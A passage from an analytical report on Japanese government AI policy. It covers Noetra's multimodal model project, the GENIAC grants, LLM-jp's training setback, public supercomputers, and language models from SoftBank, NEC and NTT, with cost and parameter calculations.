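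METI's carbon target does little to support the case for Japanese models. The ministry wants AI to help cut Japan's annual emissions by about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. It got this figure by multiplying Japan's 2023 emissions by savings rates derived from International Energy Agency reports: 9.6% in industry, 4% in transport and 6.8% in buildings. These rates are estimates for AI in general, so a factory that cut its fuel use with an American model would count just as much. The project's money comes from bonds for the green transition, so NEDO needed a climate argument anyway, which may explain why this one is so prominent.

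### Ten million robots by 2040

The government expects the worker shortage to worsen as the population declines. Its robotics strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), published in March and revised in May, sets a goal of about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. The strategy covers 18 fields, including shipbuilding, logistics, shops, hospitals, nursing care, farming, disaster response and defence.

The first robots are to do fairly simple work that many fields share: inspecting buildings and equipment, carrying things, cleaning, loading pallets, handling goods, and welding or painting. Work that needs skilled fingers is planned from around 2030 because it requires better perception and much finer control. The strategy also lists obstacles that no foundation model can remove, such as the cost of buying and maintaining robots, unclear liability and the lack of safety certification.

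Any robot that works would relieve the labour shortage. A nursing home that cannot find night staff does not particularly need a Japanese robot, or one that runs a Japanese model. If the government only wanted to fill jobs, it could subsidise whichever robots were best.

Japan also wants its companies to sell the robots. The strategy aims for more than 30% of the world market by 2040, or about 20 trillion yen of an expected 60 trillion. METI said in January that Japanese companies held 65.9% of the 0.8-trillion-yen market for industrial robots in 2022. They held only 11.7% of the 2.8-trillion-yen market for service robots, which are used outside factories, and were far behind American and Chinese companies. Most of the 18 fields are outside manufacturing, so Japan's strength in factory robots will not automatically carry over to them.

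The strategy relies on a cycle in which robots at work produce data, the data improve the models, and better models make it worthwhile to put robots in more places. If a foreign company supplied the model and received the data, much of the benefit would go abroad. This is probably the best economic argument for a Japanese model, but it depends on having many robots at work early. Some of them will have to start without Noetra's model, because Noetra does not expect to have one that understands the physical world until around fiscal 2030. AIRoA, a Japanese association, plans to release a trial version of its own open robot model around June 2027.

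### Three objections

The most obvious weakness in the case for independence is that Noetra plans to train on NVIDIA chips. A US government willing to cut off models could also cut off chips, and Washington already restricts their sale to China. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 within hours, but processors already in Japanese data centres would keep working after an export ban. A ban would stop Japan from expanding or replacing its computers, but the harm would take years to appear. Buying chips therefore gives Japan time rather than independence, and only if Noetra's processors are delivered before a ban.

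A weaker model also slows its users down. An engineer who finishes a task in an hour with the best American system may need two with a domestic one, and a company that accepts this across thousands of employees falls behind its competitors. NEC's chief executive, Takayuki Morita, has a reasonable reply in the joint statement, where he says he wants Japanese models to expand companies' options for reasons of economic security. Companies don't have to use a domestic model for every job, and keeping one in reserve slows them down much less than switching to it entirely.

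However, METI has set a target for at least 80% of the companies that receive certain state support for physical AI to use the new model by fiscal 2030. Its definition of use is broad enough to include training on the model's synthetic data. Still, officials trying to meet the target will be tempted to favour applicants who choose the domestic model, even where a foreign one would serve those applicants better.

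The third objection is that the money might do more good if the government spent it on helping companies use AI. Japan gets nothing from a model that nobody uses, and many small companies have yet to adopt tools that already exist. METI replies that it does both. It has a separate subsidy that helps small and medium-sized companies buy software, including AI, and the robotics strategy supports buyers and makers of robots together, explicitly abandoning the older approach of developing a technology first and promoting its use afterwards. But METI does not explain why another 100 billion yen for a foundation model would be worth more than the same sum spent on adoption.

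Adoption looks like the better investment for easing the labour shortage and saving energy. But it does nothing for security of supply, and it can increase the risk of disruption by making more companies rely on services from abroad. 田邉 and 新田 recommend that the government both diversify its suppliers and develop a domestic base. They advise companies to use several models and prepare procedures for switching between them, which costs far less than training a new model and could have limited the damage in June.

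### To overtake America and China, or to take another road?

People involved in the project have described its aim in noticeably different ways.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| March | NEDO | A globally competitive model on which Japanese companies can build physical AI |
| 12 April | Unnamed sources of Jiji Press | Overtake the American and Chinese companies that lead in AI |
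| 13 April | METI | First equal the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, then add more kinds of data and deeper reasoning |
| 16 July | Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba | Help Japan become a global leader in physical AI |

The official aim changed little between April and July. NEDO had already put robots and factories at the centre in March. April's talk of overtaking everyone came from unnamed sources and was probably never an accurate description of the official aim. METI's own, much more modest version was dated a day later.

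METI's first goal is also modest because reaching it would give Japanese companies a model only about as good as those they can already download for free. The gain would be control over the data, the design and the next version. The standard for meeting the goal will also rise, since the open models that companies use in 2028 will be much better than those of 2026.

Manufacturing offers Japan a more distinctive route, because Japanese companies have data and customers that American and Chinese developers lack. The robotics strategy describes Japan as a "third pole" beside the two countries, but it also warns that carmakers, chip companies and other newcomers, mainly from America and China, are entering robotics with enormous amounts of capital.

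## What have government programmes funded besides Noetra?

The Japanese government began funding language models in 2023 through several ministries. *LLM-jp-3 and beyond* (Oda, 2025) lists the support available in fiscal 2024. METI paid for computers and for developers to use them. The education ministry funded universities, the research institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which leads LLM-jp. NICT, under the communications ministry, was building a model with its own data and machines, and the Cabinet Office supported medical models.

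### A language model trained without GPUs

In May 2024, seven universities, companies and institutes released Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on RIKEN's supercomputer Fugaku, which has general-purpose CPUs built by Fujitsu and no GPUs. According to Tokyo Tech News' *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024), GPUs were scarce worldwide, and the team wanted to show that Japanese chips could be used to train such a model.

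Developers write most training software for GPUs, so the team first had to adapt a common training program, Megatron-DeepSpeed, to Fugaku. Most of the computation in training is multiplying large matrices, and the team then made the software library that does this six times as fast.

The remaining problem was communication between the 13,824 Fugaku nodes the team used, each with one processor, which had to exchange results constantly. The team combined three ways of dividing the work, presumably the usual ones Oda describes: giving different text to copies of the model, splitting each matrix between processors, and putting different layers on different processors. With a faster communication library as well, the nodes exchanged data three times as fast as before.

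The internet company CyberAgent supplied the 380 billion tokens of training data, about 60% of them Japanese. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) called this small compared with English-language models trained on trillions of tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 3 × 10^22 operations, a fortieth of the figure for PLaMo-100B. The model scored 5.5 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades the answers. According to its developers, no other open model trained in Japan on original data had done better.

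The team stopped at that size because of the hardware. A Fugaku node can perform at most 12.3 trillion half-precision operations a second in normal mode, according to *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021). Each H100 GPU that trained PLaMo-100B sustained about 44 times that rate. Even at their theoretical limit, the 13,824 nodes would have matched only about 315 of those GPUs. The project showed that Japan could train a language model on its own chips, but also that a competitive model would need different ones.

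### LLM-jp published its failures too

LLM-jp began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 language researchers, who worried that models trained mainly in English would overshadow Japanese culture. It had more than 1,500 participants a year later (*LLM-jp*, 2024) and over 2,600 by March 2026. The group publishes its models, training text and software, and reports what went wrong.

LLM-jp released its first model, with 13 billion parameters, in October 2023. Its next goal was a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with about 172 billion. Jun Suzuki, who leads model building at LLM-jp, explained in *大規模言語モデルの事前学習* (2024) why this is difficult. There is plenty of published advice on models of up to about 10 billion parameters, but much of it doesn't work above 100 billion. Few organisations have trained models that large, and each has done so only a few times. Such models don't fit on one GPU,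 machines break down more often, and training is more likely to become unstable.

LLM-jp started the large run in April 2024 with computing time from GENIAC, on machines rented from Google Cloud. The model learned far too slowly. The cause was a single setting in AdamW, the standard method for adjusting parameters during training. Leaving out some details, AdamW changes each parameter by

step = learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε)

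Here m is a running average of the corrections computed from recent batches of text, and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v keeps the steps at a sensible size even when the corrections are tiny. The small number ε only prevents division by zero.

LLM-jp had set ε to 10^-5, the value in Meta's report on Llama 2, but the corrections in a very large model can be smaller than that. If √v is 10^-6 for some parameter, an ε of 10^-5 makes the divisor eleven times too large, and the parameter hardly moves. An ε of 10^-8 makes the divisor only 1% too large. In LLM-jp's comparison, training was about three times as fast with ε at 10^-8.

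The mistake wasted a lot of computation. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* made two of the failed models public, one trained on 0.7 trillion tokens and the other on 1.4 trillion. Training the second took about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, more than training PLaMo-100B did. LLM-jp also had to restart two smaller models, and it seems to have dropped a 70-billion-parameter model from its schedule, since that model is missing from the list of released models. After LLM-jp reported the problem, it found that at least one other Japanese organisation had run into it as well.

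By the end of the GENIAC period in mid-August, the restarted run had covered only about 0.4 trillion tokens. LLM-jp continued training on Sakura Internet's machines with funding from the education ministry, and finished on 13 December 2024. The final model was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, counting some Japanese text twice. NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* reports that the model narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was two years old by then.

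The LLM-jp-3 172B base model was not "fully open" at first. NII's terms of use (*「LLM-jp-3 172B」利用規約*) required users to apply for permission and barred them from passing the model on. Oda admits that the public reacted badly. LLM-jp has since adopted a policy of releasing models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and redistribution.

The LLM-jp-4 models of April 2026 came out under that licence. Before training them, the researchers tested which of five changes to the training text would help. Testing every combination would have taken 32 training runs, each costing millions of yen. They instead tested eight combinations. Each change appeared in four of them, independently of the others, to allow a separate estimate of its effect. Only one change, adding a large collection of mathematical text, clearly improved the results.

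LLM-jp's next release is the closest to what Noetra has to build. LLM-jp-4-VL 9B beta, published on 14 April, can answer questions about pictures and documents. The developers joined a Google image encoder (a network that turns pictures into numbers) to their own 8-billion-parameter model and trained the result on about 33 million examples. Its average score on ten tasks was about the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, according to a talk by NII's director, Sadao Kurohashi, *知識基盤の構築* (2026). It did better than Qwen's model on Japanese culture and common sense, with about a tenth as much multimodal training data. But it handles only still images and text, while Noetra's model must also handle video, sound and physical measurements.

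Two larger models are due by March 2027, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026). The larger has 332 billion parameters, of which 31 billion are active for each token. Training it on 12 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly as many as the successful 172-billion-parameter run. So far, then, LLM-jp has improved its models mainly through better data and design rather than much larger training runs.

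### What GENIAC pays for

GENIAC mainly helps companies and research institutes pay for GPUs. According to slides by the METI official 杉之尾, METI set aside 29 billion yen (roughly $190 million at the time) for GENIAC and trials with company data in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023. For comparison, Suzuki estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost Meta about $349 million at Google's rental prices. Meta surely paid less because it owns its machines, but GENIAC divided its money among many projects.

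| Round | Development period | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | 10 |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 20 |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 24 |
| 4 | Fiscal 2026 | 16 |

METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced the fourth round on 4 June.

METI's first round produced PLaMo-100B and part of LLM-jp's large model. Some other recipients, such as ABEJA, built on foreign models. In this round, a reserved GPU server incurred costs for the whole period whether or not the developer used it. A team that lost two months to a bad setting, roughly as LLM-jp did, could not save its computing time for later.

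Later rounds moved towards specialised models. The third included a model that writes programs for factory controllers and another that interprets satellite images, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*. In the fourth, ABEJA is building an assistant for car mechanics, KDDI a model for drones, and Sakana AI an agent with knowledge of Japanese institutions and customs, according to NEDO's *「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*.

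The programme has also begun to award prizes for AI applications. According to NEDO (2026), a competition offered 800 million yen in total for applications such as turning factory workers' unwritten knowledge into usable records or speeding up work like patent examination.

### Did GENIAC work?

There seems to be no public, independent evaluation of the whole programme. NEDO has published summaries of individual projects, but the one on LLM-jp, *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*, reads like the developers' own account. It reasonably presents the discovery of the correct ε as an achievement, but doesn't mention the computing time lost. It also predicts that the finished model would approach GPT-4. A few months later, the model scored 0.613 on LLM-jp's own set of Japanese tests, compared with 0.590 for GPT-3.5.

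Outsiders will also find the later projects hard to judge, because METI's terms for 2026 allow developers of specialised models to keep the model, data and code private. The developers must share what they learned, for instance in a blog post or a talk.

Two years after GENIAC began, NEDO, the agency that runs it, wrote in its basic plan for the new project that Japan's specialised models still depended on foreign ones. GENIAC did achieve one of its aims by training engineers who had never handled a large training run, including people now working on Noetra's model. But it did not produce a domestic base model that Japanese companies preferred to foreign ones.

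### Data and robots

On 14 May 2026, METI and NEDO chose eleven projects of two new kinds under GENIAC. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026) reports that nine of them will develop ways to make industrial data usable for AI. In one of the nine, JTEKT, a maker of car parts and machine tools, will work with the language-model company Stockmark. They will convert drawings, manuals and other internal documents into a form AI can use, and try to record what experienced workers know but have never written down, according to Washinmura's *JTEKT Participates in GENIAC Project for AI-Ready Manufacturing Data* (2026).

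NEDO pays the full cost of these projects, up to 500 million yen each under the terms METI drafted in *「ＧＥＮＩＡＣ」の今後の公募に関する検討状況について*. In return, participants must publish their methods in enough detail for others to copy them. They don't have to publish the data, but they must work out the conditions under which they could share it with model developers. This could make it easier for Noetra to get data from its shareholders.

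The other two projects concern foundation models that directly control vehicles, drones or ships. Washinmura's *Turing Selected for Research and Development of Robot Foundational Models (GENIAC)* (2026) reports that Turing, a Tokyo company developing self-driving cars, won one of them, its fourth GENIAC award. The call had a budget of about 20 billion yen. The state pays half the costs for large companies and two thirds for small ones, for up to three years. Developers must test their models in real conditions.

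A later call covered general-purpose robots. One project, starting in October 2026, will build a two-legged robot with five-fingered hands and a model to control it. Robot data is scarce, and the developers want 10,000 hours of recorded work from 30 robots by August 2027 and 150,000 hours from 200 robots by September 2029, according to NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）*. The robot association AIRoA will meanwhile put robots in at least 35 homes and publish 7,000 hours of data from them, plus 6,000 hours from mock homes.

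### Public computers and subsidised private ones

METI spent much more on AI computers than on the people using them. The budget that gave GENIAC 29 billion yen also provided 156.6 billion yen for the computers, with 116.6 billion going to private companies and 40 billion to AIST.

AIST runs ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI research. It was Japan's largest AI machine in 2023, with a capacity of 0.8 × 10^18 operations a second, and the new funding was meant to raise that to 4.25 × 10^18. ABCI normally limits how many jobs a user can run at once and for how long, which rules out training a large model. ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program* describes a special scheme for this training, which began with language models in fiscal 2023 and expanded to other generative models a year later. LLM-jp used ABCI for an early trial of its large model and then trained LLM-jp-4 on the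 upgraded machine.

In April 2024, METI promised up to 72.5 billion yen to five companies building AI supercomputers, according to Jiji Press' *スパコン整備に725億円補助 AI開発、KDDIなど支援* (2024). Sakura Internet was to receive 50.1 billion yen and KDDI 10.2 billion. Later that year, NII used an education ministry grant to rent machines from Sakura Internet. The state was therefore helping a supplier buy GPUs and a customer rent them. This makes sense if the aim is to have a Japanese cloud industry, but it makes the total cost to taxpayers harder to see.

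University researchers still have too few GPUs. The education ministry reported in *AI for Science に不可欠な計算基盤の環境整備* (2026) that the shared academic machines were nearly full, and offered 7.6 billion yen for two or three sites with about 500 GPUs each, while Noetra plans to use about 27,500 GPUs. Kurohashi estimates that a service running models for 1.4 million academics and students would need about 400 servers, normally with eight GPUs each, and cost 10.5 billion yen a year.

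### NICT's Japanese text

NICT trains models on its own computers, using Japanese web pages it collects. In July 2023 it announced an early model with 40 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 350 gigabytes of Japanese text. In fiscal 2025 it prepared 44.3 terabytes of text, more than a hundred times as much.

NICT's text collection may now be more useful than any model it builds, and as a public institute it has no products to protect by withholding the text. The collection's value to others depends on whether NICT may share it. Web pages belong to their authors, and a right to train on them does not automatically include a right to redistribute them. LLM-jp handles this by sorting its sources into those it may distribute, those it may only let people search, and those it may only use for training.

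### From many grants to one commission

Until 2025, METI gave many developers a little help to see which did well. It announced a different approach on 26 December 2025, when the plan for GENIAC's next calls mentioned a separate project for a multimodal foundation model. That project became Noetra's. The two programmes now run side by side on very different terms.

| | GENIAC grants for specialised models, 2026 | Noetra's project |
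|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 16 projects in the fourth round | One project with two contractors |
| State's share of eligible costs | Half for large companies, two thirds for small ones | All |
| Duration | Six months, or up to a year for some models trained from scratch | Five years, with yearly reviews |
| Purpose | Models for particular industries and tasks | A common base for such models |

Noetra's budget for fiscal 2026 alone is about 13 times the 29 billion yen that GENIAC started with. A six-month grant can pay for a useful surgical model, but a competitive general model needs thousands of GPUs and years of repeated attempts, so dividing the money among 20 teams would give none of them enough. The disadvantage of concentrating the money is that METI can no longer compare results. When LLM-jp's run failed in 2024, other GENIAC projects carried on. Noetra has an exploratory track at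 AIST, but no rival is building the same model with the same support.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan, but it did not fund any models. The cabinet approved the resulting AI Basic Plan on 23 December. The plan lists research on energy-efficient foundation models among the government's tasks, and NEDO cites this in support of the new project. For model builders, this meant that developing a domestic foundation model was now the policy of the whole government and not just of METI. The money came separately, through the fiscal 2026 budget.

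GENIAC is also becoming a source of results and data for Noetra. Its robot developers must share their results with the multimodal project, in a form still to be agreed. Under METI's draft terms, companies that build datasets with GENIAC money may restrict who receives them, but they cannot exclude the winner of the multimodal contract. Noetra therefore has a claim to some industrial data even if its shareholders choose not to share theirs.

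According to NEDO and METI's February briefing for applicants, robot developers must follow the two bodies' instructions, where necessary, on which base model they use and which models generate their synthetic data. Officials could use this rule to keep developers from using a foreign model with a risky licence, or to create customers for Noetra and so help METI meet its adoption target.

NEDO is paying for closer supervision this time, with up to 2.8 billion yen budgeted for a contractor to follow foreign research, check Noetra's progress and recommend changes until March 2028. NEDO's specification also requires the contractor to help design the stage-gate criteria, gather evidence on whether the project meets its goals, and promote it through a website and events. Because the contractor must promote the project, it is poorly placed to report that the project is failing, so the outside experts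 on the stage-gate committee will need their own evidence.

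## What language models did SoftBank, NEC and NTT build?

SoftBank, NEC and NTT had each been building language models for some years when SoftBank and NEC founded Noetra, which NTT did not join. SoftBank built one of the largest models in Japan but sells a smaller one. NTT kept its model small enough to run on a single GPU. NEC advertises its models' speed but publishes few details about them.

### SoftBank built big and sold small

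SoftBank develops its Sarashina models through a subsidiary, SB Intuitions. Hironobu Tamba ran the subsidiary before becoming Noetra's president, so the models are the best record of his earlier work.

SB Intuitions released six models on 14 June 2024 (SB Intuitions, 2024). Sarashina1 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters. The developers applied what they learned from Sarashina1 to Sarashina2, which came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion. They planned to have a model with 390 billion parameters by March 2025, and SoftBank said it then aimed to reach a trillion.

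The large model, Sarashina2-8x70B, came out on 8 November 2024, more than four months early. SB Intuitions (2024) gave its size as 400 billion parameters, while SoftBank usually gives 460 billion. PromptLayer's *sarashina2-8x70b*, a third-party page, gives the most precise figure, 465 billion.

SB Intuitions reached that size with sparse upcycling, a method that turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. In each layer of Sarashina2-70B, the developers made eight copies of the part that processes each token separately, to serve as the experts. They kept a single copy of the part that relates tokens to each other. They then added a routing component and trained the whole model further so that the identical copies could specialise.

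The result has 465 billion parameters, not 8 × 70 = 560 billion, because the experts share part of the model. If C is the copied part and S the shared part, in billions of parameters:

S + C = 70

S + 8C = 465

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 7C = 395, so C is about 56 billion and S about 14 billion. If the router picks two experts for each token, as is common in this design, each token uses about 126 billion parameters. Sarashina2-8x70B would then be closer in computation per token to PLaMo-100B than to an ordinary model with 465 billion parameters. Upcycling was a sensible shortcut, but it means that the total parameter count probably overstates SB Intuitions' experience with very large training runs.

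Few companies could have used the model, because its licence prohibits commercial use and running it at its published precision requires at least a dozen large GPUs.

SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2.2-3B* has about 3 billion parameters. The company trained it on 10 trillion tokens in three phases, according to PromptLayer's *sarashina2.2-3b*. That is more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for PLaMo-100B. By the usual formula, training took about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, which is a lot for such a small model, but running it takes little computation. The model's MIT licence allows almost any use, including commercial.

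Sarashina mini is the model SoftBank sells to companies. SoftBank (2025) described it as a lightweight model built on experience with the 460-billion-parameter one. SoftBank first tried it internally, according to its *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*. Since 28 November 2025, business customers have been able to connect their own software to it.

SoftBank also offers Sarashina on Cloud PF Type A, a cloud service for companies and local governments that want to keep control of their data. It announced the start in eastern Japan on 30 June 2026 and planned to add western Japan in October, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026). SoftBank owns the data centres, but it built the service on Oracle Alloy, a package that lets partners run Oracle's cloud software themselves (SoftBank, 2026). Customers who want to avoid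 American suppliers therefore still depend on Oracle for the cloud software.

On 13 October SB Intuitions opened a free trial website to the public. It has a chat page and gives programmers access to six Sarashina models (林, 2026, *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*). Users log in with a Google account.

### SoftBank also sells OpenAI's models

SoftBank also offers Japanese companies OpenAI's models, an American alternative to Sarashina. In February 2025 SoftBank Group and OpenAI announced a joint venture to sell Japanese businesses a system called Crystal intelligence, which combines OpenAI's models with each customer's own data. SoftBank Group also said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies. The joint venture, SB OAI Japan, started on 5 November 2025, the day SoftBank announced the Sarashina mini service.

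SoftBank can recommend OpenAI's models for difficult work and Sarashina for data that must stay in Japan. This is good business, but it also lets SoftBank make money from AI even if Sarashina falls behind.

SoftBank has kept buying computers. In July 2025 it announced a cluster of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs that it called the largest of its type in the world, according to LabIndex's *SB Intuitions*, a page that collects news about the company. SB Intuitions does not seem to have released a trillion-parameter model, though. In April 2026, LabIndex summarised a Nikkei Asia report that SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony would build a model of that size together. Noetra, which has far more public money, seems to have taken over SoftBank's old goal.

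SB Intuitions, now under Yoshihisa Ijiri, is also moving into robots. It won a GENIAC grant in September for two-armed robots on production lines, according to its *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026). The company will train a model on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data to turn images and instructions into movements. It will then speed the model up with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a score. A separate model will predict when a task is about to fail so that a person can take over remotely.

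SB Intuitions wants a human operator to handle rare situations, whereas robot developers usually try to collect data on all of them in advance. This should reduce the data it needs and the cost of installing robots. The project competes with Noetra for engineers, and LabIndex lists at least two researchers who have left SB Intuitions, for CyberAgent and the Canadian company Cohere.

In February 2026, SB Intuitions and the public research institute NICT began joint research on detecting and suppressing inappropriate model outputs (NICT, 2026). NICT contributes language data and experience with filters for such outputs, and SB Intuitions contributes knowledge of building models.

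### NEC's emphasis on speed

NEC announced its first language model in July 2023, months before NTT did. It had 13 billion parameters and ran on a standard server with one GPU (AIwire, 2023), so customers could install it on their own premises and use it for confidential work.

From the beginning, NEC sold both its own model and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives companies access to OpenAI's models, and chose between them according to the customer's needs. It also offered consulting and software for building either one into the customer's systems.

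In December 2023, NEC (2023) said that it had doubled the amount of high-quality training data. Its model could now take in up to 300,000 Japanese characters at once, which NEC described as up to 150 times as many as other companies' models. That comparison implies a rival limit of 2,000 characters, far below that of a GPT-4 version OpenAI had announced a month earlier, which accepted 128,000 tokens. NEC was also designing a system that combines several models according to the task, so that it could add parameters and functions without starting again.

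NEC sells its models under the name cotomi. In April 2024, it introduced cotomi Pro and cotomi Light and claimed that they matched the quality of global models at more than ten times the speed (NEC, 2024). Pro v2 and Fast v2 followed from December 2024. For these, NEC claimed about twice the speed of the "most representative commercial LLM" (NEC, 2024), which may have been faster than the models in the earlier comparison.

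A model's speed depends heavily on its size because a GPU has to read all the active parameters from its memory to write each token. With only one user, this reading takes most of the time, so a model with 13 billion parameters can write about ten times as fast as one with 130 billion on the same GPU. A good Japanese tokenizer also helps, since a sentence with fewer tokens takes fewer steps. NEC's speed claims are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the models' sizes and the machines they ran on. NEC does not seem to have published the sizes of Pro, Light or their successors.

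Speed is still worth paying for in some jobs. A person gains little from text that appears faster than they can read, but an agent may call a model dozens of times before it finishes a task.

NEC released the newest version, cotomi v3, in March 2026, according to CodeNote's blog survey *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*. The survey describes the model as suited to agents and ten times as fast as GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. It lists the size as about 13 billion parameters, but NEC does not seem to have confirmed this, and the blog may have carried over the figure from 2023. If the figure is right, NEC kept its main model the same size for almost three years.

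NEC's contribution to Noetra rests partly on its claim to build models from scratch. In the joint statement with Noetra, chief executive Takayuki Morita called NEC one of the few Japanese companies that can do this and also install and operate the finished systems. NEC can certainly install and operate systems, having done so for decades, but outsiders have little way to check its claim to build models from scratch. It sells cotomi under a commercial licence and does not seem to have released the weights or a detailed account of the training, whereas outsiders can examine the weights and training text of LLM-jp's models.

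### NTT's small drum

NTT announced its first model, tsuzumi, on 1 November 2023 and named it after a Japanese hand drum. The model came in two versions, one with 7 billion parameters that ran on a single GPU and one with 0.6 billion that ran on an ordinary processor (NTT, 2023). Commercial service began on 25 March 2024, according to NTT Technical Review. The Japan Times (2023) reported that NTT hoped to earn more than 100 billion yen (then about $670 million) a year from the business by 2027.

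According to Nishida's *tsuzumi* (2024), NTT trained the larger version from scratch on over a trillion tokens of Japanese and English. By the usual formula, this took at least 4.2 × 10^22 operations, about as many as the Swallow researchers used to adapt the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to Japanese.

*NTT's LLM "tsuzumi"* (Shimizu, Nishida and Nishida, 2024) explains why NTT chose to build a small model. Most companies can't afford to train a large model, so they use one over the internet. But many hold personal or secret data that they can't safely send to an outside server. They can run a small model where the data is kept instead.

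A smaller model usually stores less knowledge. NTT tried to make up for this by removing errors and repetition from the training text and covering a wider range of subjects. It trained the 0.6-billion-parameter version mainly for particular fields and tasks. It also changed how the tokenizer chooses its vocabulary, because choosing by frequency alone includes strings that are common on Wikipedia but rare elsewhere. NTT used the dictionaries and software it had built over decades for splitting Japanese text into words to make the tokens follow word boundaries.

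Customers can adapt tsuzumi without retraining all of it. The developer leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small addition, called an adapter, on the customer's data. In a common form of this method, the adapter corrects a large table of numbers by adding the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million numbers, while thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have a total of 65,536, or 0.4% as many. One copy of the main model can therefore serve several departments or companies, each with its own adapter.

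### Why NTT stopped at about 30 billion parameters

NTT released tsuzumi 2 on 20 October 2025. It has 28.6 billion parameters, and NTT trained it from scratch on more than 10 trillion tokens, according to the abstract of *tsuzumi*. Users can switch its step-by-step reasoning on or off. NTT (2025) markets the model as light and economical, which is true of running it, but training it took at least 1.7 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, more than training PLaMo-100B took.

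NTT's choice of size depends mainly on this calculation:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters of tsuzumi 2 take up 57.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, the precision developers usually publish. Rounding them to 8 bits, a step called quantization, halves the memory to 28.6 gigabytes and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. They then fit on the 40-gigabyte version of NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU that many companies can afford.

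| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes | Memory at one byte | 80-gigabyte GPUs needed at one byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tsuzumi, larger version | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 1 |
| tsuzumi 2 | 28.6 billion | 57 GB | 29 GB | 1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 GB | 175 GB | 3 |
| Sarashina2-8x70B | 465 billion | 930 GB | 465 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model | about 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 700 GB | 9 |

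A GPU also needs memory for intermediate results about the text it is processing. A hypothetical model of tsuzumi 2's size, with 48 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, would use about 0.2 megabytes per token. The 11 gigabytes left on the A100 would hold the results for about 58,000 tokens, enough for one person to work on a long contract. If 30 people used the model at once, each would have fewer than 2,000 tokens. A large company would therefore need more than one GPU, although one can serve a small office.

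木下 (2025), in *NTT版LLM tsuzumi 2 進化のポイント*, estimates that the hardware for tsuzumi 2 costs 5 million yen (about $33,000 at the time), compared with 50 million for a model of Llama 4's size and 100 million for one of DeepSeek-V3.1's. But at the stated price of 10 million yen per H100 GPU, the 8 and 16 GPUs assumed for the larger models would cost 80 million and 160 million yen. The lower estimates seem to count only the GPUs needed to hold the parameters. On NTT's own assumptions, tsuzumi 2's hardware costs a sixteenth to a thirty-second as much as the larger models', rather than a tenth to a twentieth.

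However, the large servers can serve many more people at once, so the cost difference per user is smaller for a busy organisation. Tsuzumi has also become more expensive to run. NTT (2023) first estimated the hardware cost at 700,000 yen for the 7-billion-parameter version and 200,000 yen for the smallest version.

NTT lists two foreign models of similar size to tsuzumi 2 among its competitors, Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A company that only wants a private model on one GPU can download either, so NTT has to offer something more.

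NTT (2025) says it trained from scratch partly because customers could face legal risk if they use a model trained on material such as newspaper articles, which have led to lawsuits. NTT says it used only data that it owns or has the right to use. This may rule out less than it seems to, because Japanese copyright law generally allows developers to train on published works without permission. NTT could lawfully have used a great deal of text from the web, and it has not published its training data for others to inspect.

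NTT also argues that tsuzumi 2 is easy to specialise. It gave the model extra financial knowledge and then tested it on the written part of a Japanese financial planning exam. The model scored 54% without any practice examples, below the 60% pass mark, then 70% after training on 200 examples and 77% after 1,900. Google's older Gemma 2 scored lower at every stage, but NTT does not appear to have given it the same preparation in finance. The results are therefore better evidence that this preparation helps than that tsuzumi 2 learns faster.

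In May 2026, NTT (2026) updated tsuzumi 2 to read charts, tables and forms as images, because these often contain the most sensitive figures in business documents. The update also made the model better at handling numbers, and the model still runs on one GPU.

### The trial in Ibaraki's schools

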